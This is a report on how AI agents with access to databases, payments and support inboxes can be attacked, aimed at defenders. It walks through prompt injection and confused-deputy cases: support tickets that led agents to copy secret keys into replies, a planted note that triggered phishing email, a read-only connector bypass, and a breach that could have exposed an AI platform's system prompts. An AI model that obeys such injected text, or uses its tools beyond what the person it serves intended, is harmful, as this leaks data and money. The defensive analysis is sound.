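# How access to databases, payments and customer channels widens the attack surface of AI agents

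## What an agent with business access is and how it can be misled

An AI agent is a language model that chooses actions towards a goal and carries them out with software tools. Without tools, a model only produces text. If asked to sort out a late delivery, it suggests steps for the user to carry out ("you become its hands", as Granados (2026) puts it in *MCP 2026 changes the rules*), whereas an agent takes the steps itself. Companies now connect agents to their databases, their payment systems, and the channels they use to deal with customers (email, chat, help-desk tickets).

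Each of these connections enlarges the attack surface, which is the set of points where an attacker can put something into a system, take something out or make it act. Online shops had databases, card payments and support inboxes long before language models, but in a conventional shop program code fixes every action in advance. When an agent chooses the actions instead, ordinary text from anyone who can write to the shop may influence what happens to the records and the money.

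The best-known way to exploit this is prompt injection, which is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026), an open community that publishes security guidance, ranks it first in its latest list of risks for applications built on language models. The project compiled the list from expert opinion and thousands of real incidents. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, disclosure of sensitive information ranks second and "excessive agency" third. Excessive agency roughly means giving a model more power to act than is safe.

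### One request from start to finish

Fernhill Lamps, an invented shop, has put an agent on its support inbox. In the system prompt, which holds the model's standing instructions, the owner has told it to be polite, answer questions about orders, refund damaged goods up to £50 and pass anything else to a person. She has also connected tools for looking up orders, issuing refunds and sending replies. A customer, Maya, writes that the lamp in order 4417 arrived with a cracked shade and asks for a refund.

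The program that surrounds the model joins the standing instructions, the descriptions of the tools and Maya's message into one text and feeds it to the model. What comes out first is a tool call, a structured request by which the model makes other software act. Stripped down, it looks like this:

`{"name": "look_up_order", "arguments": {"order": "4417"}}`

The order software runs the query and returns a record containing Maya's name and address, one lamp at £38, and a delivery note that the courier typed. The program adds the record to the text and runs the model again. This time the model outputs a call to the refund tool, for £38 on order 4417. The payment system makes the refund and returns a confirmation, which the program also adds to the text. On the third pass, the model outputs a call that sends Maya a reply.

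*SoK* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, describes the same loop in general terms. The agent plans, selects a tool, executes it, updates its state, and repeats until it reaches the goal, exhausts a budget or refuses. At Fernhill, the model connected "cracked shade" to a refund, though nobody there had written code to do so. By the last pass, its input mixed the words of the owner, a customer and a courier with the output of a payment company's software.

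Many companies connect agents to tools and data sources through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. A server, the program on the tool's side, publishes a list of tools. Each tool has a name, a schema that formally defines the arguments it accepts, and usually a description. To use a tool, the agent's program sends a request with the tool's name and the arguments. According to the official Model Context Protocol blog (2026), each request in the July 2026 version is self-contained and includes the protocol version and the identity of the client software.

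The draft specification of the Model Context Protocol calls tools "model-controlled" because the model can find and invoke them without a person selecting one. It recommends that a human should always be able to deny a call, but leaves the design of that step to whoever builds the application. It requires servers to validate all inputs, implement access controls and limit the rate of calls. Validating inputs against a schema would reject a refund amount made of letters, but it would not stop a correctly formatted request for a refund the customer does not deserve.

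### On whose authority the call runs

Fernhill's database allows or refuses the look-up depending on whose login came with the call.

An agent's call to a business system may use the customer's access. When Maya has signed in to the shop's website, the agent's program passes on proof of her session, and the database returns only her orders. A call for somebody else's order fails, whatever text led the agent to make it. The call may instead use an employee's access. If Tom in customer support has an assistant built into his help-desk screen, the assistant can usually open whatever he can. Or the call may use a service account, a login that belongs to software. Fernhill's agent has to serve every customer, so the owner gives its service account the right to read every order.

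A service account is simple to set up, but every request then reaches the database with the same valid login, whether it comes from Maya or a thief. Knowing the order number, 4417, doesn't prove that someone may see the order, so developers have to make the tool check that the order belongs to the person asking. Without that check, only the model's choice of order number keeps a stranger from seeing Maya's address. The MCP specification makes the same point about shopping baskets. A basket's identifier "is a name, not a capability", so the server should check the caller's authorisation on every call.

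When an agent uses a person's login, it also becomes harder to tell who acted. If Tom's assistant issues a refund under Tom's name, the log records Tom as the one who issued it. NIST, the US standards institute, objects to shared credentials because accountability requires verifying both the identity and the permissions of whoever completes a transaction. One remedy is an "on-behalf-of" token, a credential that records that one party is acting for another. WorkOS, a company that sells identity software, says this already works for a customer service agent that processes a refund for a person, but that chains in which one agent starts another, which calls a third, remain an open problem.

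Agents often inherit the identity of a user or system, with all its privileges, according to *OWASP Top 10 Agentic Applications*, a summary by the security vendor Aikido of OWASP's separate list for agents. In joint guidance in May, the US cyber security agency CISA (2026) and its partners in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK named privilege escalation and accountability gaps among the risks of agents. TechInformed reports that they also warned that an over-privileged agent can make a single compromise more damaging.

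### What an attacker gains from reading and from writing

Permission to read and permission to write are worth different things to an attacker, and the difference varies with the kind of access.

| Access | Reading | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Database | Names, addresses, order histories, any passwords or access keys kept in tables | False delivery addresses or account emails, changed prices, deleted records |
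| Payment | Past transactions, balances, payout details | Refunds, purchases and transfers to the wrong person |
| Customer channel | Other people's messages, attachments and login codes | Messages in the company's name, and a route for sending data out |

With payments, most of the danger comes from the agent's ability to act rather than to read data. A list of past transactions can help a fraudster prepare, but a fraudulent refund loses money directly. With databases, the risks are more evenly split, since one long query can copy the whole customer list and one bad update can ruin it. A small change to a record can also give an attacker further access. For example, someone who replaces the email address on a customer's account may be able to request a new password and then shop as that customer.

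Customer channels are unusual because even reading them carries a risk. By letting the agent read its inbox, Fernhill lets anyone with an email account put text in front of the model without a login. If the agent can also send messages, an attacker can use the inbox for exfiltration, which means moving data out to someone who is not entitled to it.

Private data can also leak through a database, without any email, if an agent copies it into a record that the attacker can open, such as a support ticket. Read-only access prevents this kind of leak, as Willison (2025) observes in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, a note on a hosted database service.

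### Prompt injection and the single stream of text

In a direct prompt injection, the attacker addresses the agent as its user. For example, someone opens Fernhill's chat window and types instructions meant to override the owner's. In an indirect prompt injection, the instructions are in content that the agent reads while working, such as a web page, a ticket or the courier's delivery note. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of recruiting software that scores CVs. An applicant who never uses the software hides a sentence in their CV telling the model to approve the application.

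The same message can be a direct or an indirect injection, depending on how it reaches the agent. If a customer sends it to the support agent, the customer is that agent's user and the injection is direct. If Tom asks his assistant to summarise the morning's tickets and one of them contains the attacker's text, the injection is indirect, and Tom has done nothing unusual. Dehghantanha calls the attacker in the indirect case a "malicious content provider", who may not be a user of the agent at all.

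A model can act on a sentence in a delivery note because its input is a single sequence of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes. The sequence contains the owner's rules, Maya's complaint and the courier's note. A database engine can keep a command apart from the values inside it, which is how shops stop the older attack called SQL injection. David C argues that a language model has no such division. It predicts the next token from all the text so far.

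Developers use special tags to mark which parts of a model's input are the system prompt, which come from the user and which come from a tool, and they train models to rank them in that order. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes such labels as useful engineering but not a hard security boundary. To find out why, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, wrapped identical passages in different tags and trained small classifiers to recognise, from a model's internal activity, which tag a passage carried. When a passage was written in the style of one source but tagged as another, the classifiers mostly picked the source it sounded like. Over 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attacker succeeded in 2 per cent of those where the model's confusion about sources was lowest and 70 per cent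 of those where it was highest.

Even so, not every hidden command succeeds. In one of their tests, plain injected commands worked in at most 2 per cent of attempts on all but one of the models, so the training has some effect. They attribute this to models having largely learned to recognise familiar attacks, which helps little against unfamiliar wording.

Models can also confuse whose instruction counts even when nobody is attacking. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave 14 freely downloadable models harmless contradictions, such as five different rules for naming a field in a file, each from a different source. In one trial, the operator, who runs the system, asked for one style, a tool result contained another, and the model used the tool's. When an operator's rule came first and conflicted with later lines, the Qwen models, made by the Chinese company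 Alibaba, followed the later lines in most cases. OpenAI's gpt-oss models followed the operator more often than not. By a keyword count, no model mentioned the contradiction in more than 2.92 per cent of the replies that followed one of the conflicting instructions.

These conflicts were about file formats, and a model that handles them carelessly may still refuse to send money to a stranger. But the result bears on how much Fernhill's owner should trust her £50 limit. If the limit is only in the system prompt, the model reads it as part of its input and may not follow it. Putting the limit in the refund tool's code enforces it regardless of what the model produces.

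### The confused deputy

Security engineers have long called part of this problem the confused deputy problem. A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks it. The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, a short 1988 article about Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers.

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine code, and choose the file where it saved debugging notes. The compiler also kept usage statistics in its home directory, so the engineers had given it permission to write there. The same directory held the company's billing records. One user learned the name of the billing file and entered it as the file for the debugging notes. The operating system checked only that the compiler had permission to write to that directory, so it let the compiler overwrite the bills.

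The user had no right to write to the billing file, and nobody had bypassed any access controls. Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler running "with authority stemming from two sources", its own licence and the permissions of whoever ran it, and being unable to state which one it was using for a given file. He proposed using capabilities, tokens that each identify a file and grant the right to write to it. A user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, but could not direct it to write to the billing file without a capability for that file too.

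Fernhill's agent is in the same position as the compiler. Its service account corresponds to the compiler's licence, and the order number in a customer's message to the file name. If a stranger supplies Maya's order number, the agent can read out her address without anyone checking that the stranger is allowed to have it, because the database checks only the agent's permission.

Hardy could point to the single field through which the user misdirected the compiler, and engineers could repair it. With an agent, however, anything in the input may sway its choice of action, which is why David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and doubts that anyone will eliminate the weakness. He suggests treating the worst outcome of a prompt injection as whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. At Fernhill, the attacker could access every order record, issue any refund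 the payment system will accept, and send email from the shop's own address. Most attempts will achieve far less, but the owner cannot count on that.

### The lethal trifecta and least privilege

Simon Willison, the programmer who popularised the term prompt injection, offers a quicker test for one kind of harm. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), he warns against combining private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out in one agent. Fernhill's agent has all three in the order records, the inbox and the reply tool, so it fails the test. If it only drafted replies and Tom sent them, he might notice a stranger's address in the text. But he would have to read each draft, and he may stop doing so after a hundred similar complaints.

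The trifecta describes data theft, so an agent that passes the test can still be unsafe in other ways. Untrusted text can mislead an agent into issuing a false refund if it has a tool that moves money, or into deleting records if it has permission to delete. Neither attack requires private data or an outgoing message.

The older rule of least privilege, which gives each person or program only the permissions its task needs, also covers these cases. Fernhill could limit the look-up tool to the signed-in customer's orders. It could limit the refund tool to one payment per order, never above the purchase price or £50, and only to the original card. An injected instruction might still reach the model, but the model could do much less in response. David C quotes a version of the rule, from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, under which a model that processes a party's text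 drops to that party's privileges. An agent reading a stranger's email, for example, would then have no more than the stranger's permissions.

Strict limits make service worse. Customers forget their passwords, order as guests or write from a work address, and an agent that can't open anything for them sends each one to Tom. That gives the owner a commercial reason to grant broader access than most requests need. Even narrow permissions can be misused, since somebody with an undamaged £38 lamp can still claim that the shade arrived cracked.

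## How a conventional shop is attacked

Before Fernhill Lamps had an agent, it sold through a conventional shop. Attackers could already reach its records and money, but they had to find a mistake in the code, get hold of a password or exploit a badly written rule. Developers have had decades to work out where to stop each kind of attack.

### SQL injection and the parameterised query

Most shops keep their records in a database that takes commands in a language called SQL. When Tom in customer support types a surname into a search box, the shop's code turns it into a query. For a customer called Hill, the query might be:

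`SELECT email FROM customers WHERE surname = 'Hill'`

The quotation marks show where the surname begins and ends. If the code pastes what Tom types between them, it will fail on a surname like O'Neill. The database treats the apostrophe as the closing mark, reads the surname as "O", and then tries to process "Neill" as part of the command. That isn't valid SQL, so the database returns an error.

An attacker can deliberately end the value early by typing a quotation mark, as Mr O'Neill does by accident. They then add valid SQL, such as a condition that is true for every customer, and the database returns the whole table instead of one row. This is called SQL injection, and with other commands it can also change or delete records.

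The standard defence is a parameterised query. The developer writes the command first, with a placeholder where the value will go:

`SELECT email FROM customers WHERE surname = ?`

The program passes the surname separately, so the database never treats it as part of the command. The database now reads the apostrophe in "O'Neill" as part of the name. It also looks up the attacker's text as a surname and finds no match. According to OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet*, a database queried this way will always distinguish code from data, whatever the user types.

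Placeholders work only for values, however, not for the names of tables or columns. For those names, OWASP recommends using ones from the program's own code or, failing that, checking the user's text against a list of permitted names. It also recommends limiting what each database account may do, in case an injection succeeds anyway. A login page, for example, needs to read usernames and passwords but not change them, so its account should have read-only access to them.

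### Skimmed cards, stolen passwords and misused rules

Card skimming happens in the customer's browser. The attacker adds a script to the checkout page, and the script copies the card details and sends them to the attacker without the customer noticing.

An attacker needs a way to change the shop's pages to add the script, so the main defences are prompt security updates and tight control over who can edit the pages. A shop can also give browsers a list of the sites its pages may load scripts from or send data to, but the list has to include the companies the shop relies on. *Hackers abused Stripe and Google Tag Manager* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a campaign that stored stolen payment details with Stripe, a payment company. A shop that takes payments through Stripe would probably already have Stripe on its list.

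Attackers also try to get in through the login page, either by guessing thousands of passwords or by trying ones stolen from another site in the hope that people have reused them. A customer's password opens one account, while a staff password may open the shop's control panel. Security Affairs' *MagentoCore skimmer already infected 7,339 Magento stores* describes an older campaign in which attackers tried to guess the passwords to the control panels of shops running Magento, a widely used shop program. The skimmer ended up on 7,339 of them. Shops can stop this by limiting the number of login attempts and asking for a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone.

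People can abuse a shop's refund and discount rules without breaking into its systems. Someone might open five accounts to use a first-order voucher five times, or return an old lamp in the box of a new one. The code runs as written, so the owner has to write a better rule, such as one voucher per delivery address, or have someone open the returned box before issuing the refund.

Customers can also change a value in a request. If the web address of Maya's order page ends in 4417, she can try 4418. OWASP warns that the application may have permission to fetch a record even when the person asking does not. A parameterised query doesn't prevent this, because 4418 is a valid order number. The shop's code needs the same ownership check as the Fernhill agent's look-up tool.

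The conventional shop does have one advantage. If its code blocks refunds after 30 days, nothing a customer writes in the comments box will change the outcome.

### SessionReaper and StyleSmuggler

Thousands of shops run the same software, so one flaw can expose them all. In August 2025, a researcher found a critical flaw in every version of Magento and its commercial counterpart, Adobe Commerce. It could let an attacker take full control of a shop without logging in. Sansec, a Dutch company that sells protection for online shops, named the flaw SessionReaper and tracked the attacks that followed (*SessionReaper, unauthenticated RCE in Magento & Adobe Commerce*, 2025).

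The flaw was in how the software handled sessions, the records that a shop's server keeps of each visitor from page to page. The software stores a session as text and later rebuilds it into working parts of the program. In the attacks that Sansec observed, the attacker used a feature meant for customers' addresses to upload a file disguised as a session. When the software rebuilt the session, it ran the attacker's code. The software should have rejected the file, and it should not have rebuilt program parts from a stranger's text. Adobe's emergency patch fixed the rebuilding but still allowed the upload.

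Adobe released that patch on 9 September and advised shops to install it within 30 days. On 22 October, a security company published a technical analysis of the flaw, and attacks began the same day. Sansec blocked over 250 attempts that day and found that only 38 per cent of shops had installed the patch, according to its article *SessionReaper attacks have started, 3 in 5 stores still vulnerable*. By 26 October, attacks had reached 49 per cent of all Magento shops, and by 1 November 81 per cent.

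Those last two figures count shops that attackers tried to break into, and many attempts will have failed. Sansec estimated on 26 October that attackers had broken into 16 to 18 per cent of all Magento shops and left a backdoor, a hidden way to return. Sansec profits from alarm about such attacks, so its estimate calls for some caution. Adobe did confirm that attackers were using the flaw, and it shortened its recommended deadline for installing the fix from 30 days to 72 hours.

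Many SessionReaper victims could have prevented the attack by installing the patch. No patch existed for StyleSmuggler when attackers began using it on 4 September 2026. SecurityWeek's *Adobe Commerce Zero-Day Exploited to Backdoor Online Stores* (2026) reports that it worked even on shops with the August patches. Adobe (2026) released a fix on 7 September and gave the flaw the maximum severity score of 10.0.

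StyleSmuggler used the shop's own email. Magento writes its messages from templates with blanks for details such as a customer's name. Holm Security's *Cybercriminals are backdooring online stores running Magento and Adobe Commerce* explains that the software should treat whatever fills a blank as plain text. The attacker got code past that check by making the shop generate a failure report. The shop then ran the code while producing its standard failed-payment email, so no employee or customer had to open anything.

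One of the groups using the flaw left its own server unprotected. Cybernews (2026), in *3.800 Onlineshops über Magento- und Adobe-Commerce-Schwachstellen gehackt*, found that the server held data from at least 3,834 websites, mostly shops, which together had handled at least 2 million orders in 2026. The group had installed card skimmers and stolen the private keys that shops use with payment services such as Braintree. The number of stolen cards is unknown because the skimmers sent most of their data to servers that the group had protected.

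### How far the comparison with SQL injection holds

In both SQL injection and StyleSmuggler, software runs a stranger's data as a command. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre thinks prompt injection's resemblance to such attacks is dangerous, because developers who learned to fix SQL injection may expect an equivalent of the placeholder. In his view, nothing in a language model can do the same job.

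David C doesn't think filters can prevent prompt injection, because a filter can block a known phrase but an attacker has endless ways to reword it. He therefore tells buyers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection, and says a language model may be a poor choice for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

His worry comes partly from the history of SQL injection. Researchers first described it in the 1990s, but the attacks peaked around 2010, after developers had built SQL into many websites with little protection. Safer defaults came only after a decade of breaches, and he now considers the flaw rare on websites. Companies are adding language models to their applications in much the same way, and he expects a similar wave of breaches if they don't design for prompt injection.

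In practice, conventional software doesn't always keep commands separate from data. A database does so only where a developer has used the means provided, and a placeholder can't protect a column name. Adobe's shop software, with no language model involved, let strangers' text run as code twice in about a year. Once Adobe's engineers had found the route that StyleSmuggler took, they could close it in code, however an attacker might word the next attempt. By contrast, training a model to ignore one malicious sentence doesn't ensure that it will ignore the next.

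The comparison with SQL injection also leaves out authorisation. A parameterised query in the agent's look-up tool would not stop the model from retrieving Maya's order for a stranger. The ownership check would, so a well-established and reliable control can prevent some of the harm from prompt injection.

The remedy doesn't cover actions the agent is allowed to take, such as a small refund for a lamp the model wrongly classifies as damaged. A placeholder works because the developer knows the form of the command before the customer types anything. Fernhill's owner wanted an agent because she couldn't list in advance everything customers would write or what the agent should do in response.

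### The intrusion into McKinsey's Lilli

SQL injection still turns up, and it can do new kinds of damage when the database serves a language model. In February 2026, the security startup CodeWall ran a test in which its own agent attacked Lilli, the live internal AI platform that the consulting firm McKinsey uses for chat, document analysis and search. CodeWall sells automated attack testing, and its account, *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, ends by asking customers to try its product.

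The agent began with Lilli's public technical documentation, which listed more than 200 endpoints, the addresses at which a program accepts requests. Of these, 22 required no login, and one of those 22 wrote users' searches to the database. It accepted requests as pairs of field names and values, the same format as the arguments in an agent's tool call. In `"order": "4417"`, for instance, `order` is the field name and `4417` is the value. Lilli's developers had parameterised the values but inserted the field names directly into the SQL.

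They had missed the case in which OWASP calls for a list of permitted names. CodeWall's agent noticed the mistake because the database's error messages repeated the field names. It used further error messages to work out the structure of the query, and after 15 rounds it was receiving live data. CodeWall claims that within two hours the agent had full read and write access to the production database and could reach 46.5 million chat messages, 728,000 files and 57,000 user accounts.

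Lilli's system prompts were in the same database. According to CodeWall, an attacker could have rewritten them with a single command, skewing the financial advice consultants received or removing the rules about what Lilli should refuse. CodeWall does not claim to have changed any prompts.

It notified McKinsey on 1 March and published its account on 9 March. McKinsey's *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026), published on 11 March, confirmed the vulnerability and said the company had fixed it within hours. McKinsey's investigation, supported by an outside forensics firm, found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised party had accessed client data or confidential client information.

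In *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform* (2026), Edward Kiledjian considers the flaw credible but the claims about its scale unproven. He objects that CodeWall did not distinguish between what its agent could have reached, what it opened and what it took. The agent might have retrieved the 46.5 million messages or only counted the rows, and CodeWall published no screenshots or other proof to show which. He also questions whether McKinsey's disclosure policy, which CodeWall cites as its justification, allowed anyone to explore a production database. Kiledjian based his opinion on public documents and had no access to McKinsey's logs.

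The two companies' accounts may both be true. CodeWall says its agent read employees' search histories, while McKinsey mentions only client information. A search history could well mention a client, but it doesn't have to. McKinsey doesn't mention the system prompts in its statement, so CodeWall is the only source for the claim that an outsider could have rewritten them.

D'Angelo, in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure*, treats the Lilli breach as an ordinary security failure that happened to reach an AI system. Kiledjian agrees, and they are right about how the agent got in. Even the danger of rewritten text has a parallel in conventional shops. Infosecurity Magazine's *Hackers Infect 953 Online Stores With Scanner-Evading Code* describes a campaign in which attackers stored a malicious script among the page content in shops' databases, and the script then ran in visitors'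 browsers. The attackers could still write to the database after the script was deleted, and one fully patched shop became infected an hour after a scan found it clean.

A scanner can at least look for a malicious script, because it is code, although this one avoided detection by sending nothing harmful to visitors that looked like scanners. A malicious change to a system prompt may be just one more plain English sentence among many. CodeWall claims that such a change "leaves no log trail". Kiledjian calls this too absolute, since a company that logs database changes or keeps old versions of its prompts might well notice.

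McKinsey could also have limited the damage beforehand by restricting the endpoint's database account. An endpoint that saves searches only needs permission to add rows to one table. If the account had been limited to that, the same mistake with field names would not have let anyone rewrite Lilli's instructions.

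## Database access: support tickets that made agents leak or alter records

An agent that answers open-ended questions about a database is harder to restrict than Lilli's search endpoint, which only had to save searches. Developers often let such an agent write its own SQL and give it a login that can access every table. Several security companies have shown that someone with no database login can misuse that access by filing a support ticket. They attacked test databases they had set up themselves, so no real customer lost data.

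### The Supabase demonstration

In July 2025, General Analysis, an AI security company, published a demonstration built on Supabase, a service that hosts Postgres databases for developers. Developers can connect agents to these databases through an MCP server. According to Anthropic's connector directory, Supabase's connector includes tools that run SQL, change the database's structure and pause a whole project.

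Three parties used the database in the demonstration, each with different permissions, according to *When AI Has Root* by Pomerium, which sells a gateway for controlling agents. The customer, writing through a public form, could only create a ticket and add messages to it. The support worker could read and answer tickets but had no access to sensitive tables. The developer used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running on one of Anthropic's Claude models. That agent connected with a key called `service_role`, which let it run any SQL on any table.

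One table, `integration_tokens`, held the company's access keys to other services. Anyone with a key can use that service in the company's name. Neither the customer nor the support worker could open the table.

The attacker filed a ticket through the public form, with instructions for Cursor's agent to copy the private table into the ticket. The database only stored the text, so nothing happened until the developer asked Cursor to show the latest open ticket. The agent looked up the structure of the database and fetched the ticket's messages, which put the attacker's text into the model's input. It then ran two queries the developer had not asked for. One read every row of the private table, and the other added those rows to the ticket as a new message. The attacker reloaded the ticket page and could read the keys.

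In the demonstration, the attacker already knew which agent the developer used and what the private table was called. A real attacker would have to guess these, or word the request loosely and rely on the agent to find a promising table.

This is another case of the confused deputy problem, with a support ticket in place of the file name in Hardy's example. The database checked the agent's login, but nothing checked whether the ticket's author was entitled to the keys.

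### Why row-level security did not apply

The database limited the customer's role through row-level security, a set of rules that determine which rows of a table each user may read or change. An ordinary table permission covers every row, so an account allowed to read Fernhill's orders table can read every order.

With row-level security, the owner adds a policy, a condition that the database tests on each row. The policy might, for example, require the customer number in the row to match the signed-in customer's. The database can then return only Maya's orders during her session, whatever query it receives.

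Some jobs, such as a nightly backup or a report on total sales, need every row, so Postgres lets an administrator exempt a login from the policies. Supabase comes with an exempt login. According to *Supabase Service Role JWT*, a reference page from the identity software company SailPoint, the `service_role` key gives full administrative access to a project, including every table. Supabase's documentation warns developers never to use such keys in a browser or expose them to customers. In the demonstration, the developer kept the key private, but the agent using it read text the customer had written.

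Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) states that MCP does not bypass row-level security, which remains "fully enforced", but adds that the server in this case was running at a higher privilege. This is accurate in a narrow sense, because the database followed its rules, which let this login skip the row-level security policies. Those policies therefore would not have stopped a company's keys from leaking.

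Pomerium overstates the problem when it concludes that row-level security can't protect data against a confused agent with too many privileges. The leak happened because the connection Cursor's agent used was exempt from row-level security. If the agent had connected with the support worker's role, the database would have blocked access to the table of keys, whatever instructions the ticket contained.

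A later replay of the attack supports this. In *Runtime Defense Against Prompt Injection in Supabase MCP*, Tansive, which develops an open-source tool for running agents, put a program between Cursor and the database to check each query against a list of tables that the agent's role could use. In the role of an app developer, the agent could read tickets but not the keys. It still followed the attacker's text and asked for the keys, but the program rejected the query.

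Administrators do need the keys, so the developer reversed the restriction for them, letting the agent read the keys but not customers' messages. The article promotes the developer's own product, but it concedes that ordinary Postgres roles could have handled the Supabase case.

### Supabase's reply and the argument over blame

Supabase said in its September 2025 reply that it knew of no reported case of a customer's data leaking through MCP. One of its engineers had complained in July that General Analysis had not followed the company's process for reporting flaws or answered its messages. Software companies ask for private reports so that they can release a fix before attackers learn of the flaw. A private report would have given Supabase some time, but no change to its code could have removed the underlying weakness in the model.

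By July, Supabase was already advising developers to use a read-only mode and had begun wrapping query results in a warning to the model not to follow commands inside them. The engineer said the published attack stopped working after that, even against weaker models such as Claude Haiku 3.5. He called these measures mitigations and did not claim they solved the problem. In its September reply, Supabase agreed that the warnings, and its experiments with models that detect dangerous text, had reduced the risk without eliminating it.

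Its main advice was never to connect an agent directly to production data, the live records that a business runs on. It also planned to add a "production mode" that would lock down riskier behaviour in projects with real customer data, and access tokens limited to particular tools and data. Another planned change would route an agent's requests through the permissions and row policies that a developer had already set up. This change deals most directly with what went wrong, since the agent would no longer be exempt from those policies.

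The set-up was arguably to blame. Supabase had built the server for developing and testing applications, and did not host it. Its documentation recommended read-only mode, which would have blocked the query that wrote the keys into the ticket. Most programs like Cursor also ask the user to approve each tool call, so a developer who read the two queries could have stopped them. But Supabase warns that users tire of approving calls and that part of a query may be off the screen.

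Willison acknowledged the recommendation to use read-only mode but wanted Supabase to warn developers much more explicitly about prompt injection. The documentation said the mode would keep the agent from making unintended changes, so a developer who trusted the agent might not have seen a reason to use it. Willison also noted that most such attacks need a user to combine several MCP servers, while Supabase's single server provided the whole lethal trifecta.

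Supabase's author admits that he first wanted to dispute the set-up, but then considered that many of Supabase's customers build alone, with help from AI, directly on their production databases, and have no security team to object. That largely answers his objection, because the developer's mistake in the demonstration was one that Supabase could expect many customers to make, and only Supabase could change the defaults for all of them.

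In read-only mode, the agent could still have read the keys, and with an email tool it might have sent them to the attacker. The mode also helps only if the software enforces it properly, which another Postgres connector did not.

### Return-to-tool

Trend Micro, a security company that sells products to defend against attacks on database agents, has published the most detailed series on them. Its first tests used Pandora, an agent it built to answer questions from a sample database. Park's *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part IV* describes three attacks on Pandora but gives no success rates.

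Pandora's prompts restricted each user to their own data, but in one attack a user obtained employees' records by supplying invented questions and answers in which the records appeared to belong to that user. The restriction was only text that the model read, like a refund limit in Fernhill's system prompt.

In another attack, the attacker left instructions in a field of a customer record, such as delivery notes. When an employee asked for a summary of the customer's purchases, the agent sent the employee's colleagues a phishing email that posed as a security notice. The third attack used a vector store, which finds saved text by similarity of meaning instead of exact words. The attacker saved an entry under a chosen title, and it could affect many users because anyone who later asked about something similar could trigger it.

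Trend Micro began a series under its TrendAI brand in May 2026 with Park's *Pwning Agentic AI Part I*, which introduces the term "return-to-tool" for an indirect prompt injection that makes an agent use its authorised tools against the person or company it serves. The term describes what the attacker does with the agent's tools once prompt injection has delivered the attacker's text to the model. The name alludes to return-oriented programming, in which an attacker who can't add code to a program strings together fragments of the code already there.

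Park calls return-to-tool a new class of attack that can't be patched and says traditional defences don't help against it. The term is useful for describing the attacks on Supabase and Pandora, but the pattern is older, since Hardy's compiler also used its legitimate authority on behalf of the wrong person. In each of Trend Micro's demonstrations, whether the traditional defences failed depended on how they were set up.

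### The read-only connector that could write

In November 2024, Anthropic released a reference MCP server for Postgres that was supposed to let agents read a database but not change it. The server ran each query in a read-only transaction, a group of commands that Postgres doesn't allow to change data. But the server passed on whatever text the agent supplied, which could contain several commands. If one of them closed the transaction, Postgres ran the rest without the restriction.

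Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) disclosed the flaw and classed it as ordinary SQL injection. A placeholder would not help, because the server exists to run SQL written by others. The researchers instead had the server send the query as a prepared statement (the mechanism behind parameterised queries), which accepts only one command at a time.

A researcher had reported the flaw privately eight days after the release, and Datadog independently reported it and supplied a patch in April 2025. Anthropic corrected the source code on 29 May and archived the project the same day, but it did not update the versions that people were downloading. In August, one of them was still being downloaded about 21,000 times a week. Another, packaged for Docker, which runs software in isolated containers, had about 1,000 weekly downloads.

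TrendAI's *Pwning Agentic AI Part II* reports that the Docker version had passed 100,000 total downloads. TrendAI notified Docker on 28 January 2026, and Docker confirmed the flaw two days later and then removed the package. TrendAI's *Pwning Agentic AI Part III* says the removal came more than a year after public disclosure, but by Datadog's dates it was a little over five months. The first private report was 14 months old by then. Download totals include repeated and automatic downloads, so they don't support Park's claim that the package was connected to agents in "countless production deployments".

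To demonstrate the danger, TrendAI built a support agent that read tickets from a Postgres database and posted replies where customers could see them. The database also held a table of login tokens and access keys. TrendAI filed a ticket written like an internal procedure, and the agent followed it, using two tool calls to read the tokens and keys and then write them into the ticket's comments. The flaw let it get around the read-only restriction. TrendAI shows one successful run and gives no success rate.

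The outcome is the same as in the Supabase demonstration, even though the developer had apparently taken the recommended precaution. However, the agent needed write permission to post replies, so its database account could not have been read-only, and the restriction existed only in the connector.

This server exists only to connect language models to databases, so there was never a time before AI agents when its flaw could have been harmless. TrendAI argues that it would have been, since no employee would type such a sequence of commands into a read-only tool. The demonstration shows that an attacker needs no access to the connector, because anyone who could file a ticket could reach the flaw through the agent.

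Datadog Security Labs recommended connecting the server through a Postgres account with restricted privileges. The database would then refuse unauthorised changes even after the read-only transaction had ended. Because the server reused connections for different requests, an attacker could still change a setting on a shared connection so that other users' queries failed if they took more than a millisecond. This would interrupt the service temporarily but wouldn't expose or alter any records.

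The same kind of flaw has since turned up in Amazon's own Postgres connector. *CVE-2026-85787* (2026), a security bulletin from Amazon Web Services, disclosed that an attacker could get past the connector's read-only limit because the connector checked queries against an incomplete list of forbidden inputs.

Five days later, AWS's *CVE-2026-87911* (2026) described a worse flaw in the same connector. An attacker could run commands on the computer hosting the database while the connector was in its default read-only mode. The attack worked only if a company ran its own Postgres server and had given the connector's account administrator rights or a special right to start programs. AWS fixed both flaws in one update. In both bulletins, it described limiting the account to the privileges it needs as the strongest control, because the database then enforces the limit "regardless of what SQL reaches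 it".

A flaw in a third connector, Postgres MCP Pro, led the news site Forkast to a similar conclusion, that developers were relying on the checks in connectors as if the database itself enforced them.

### The encrypted email addresses

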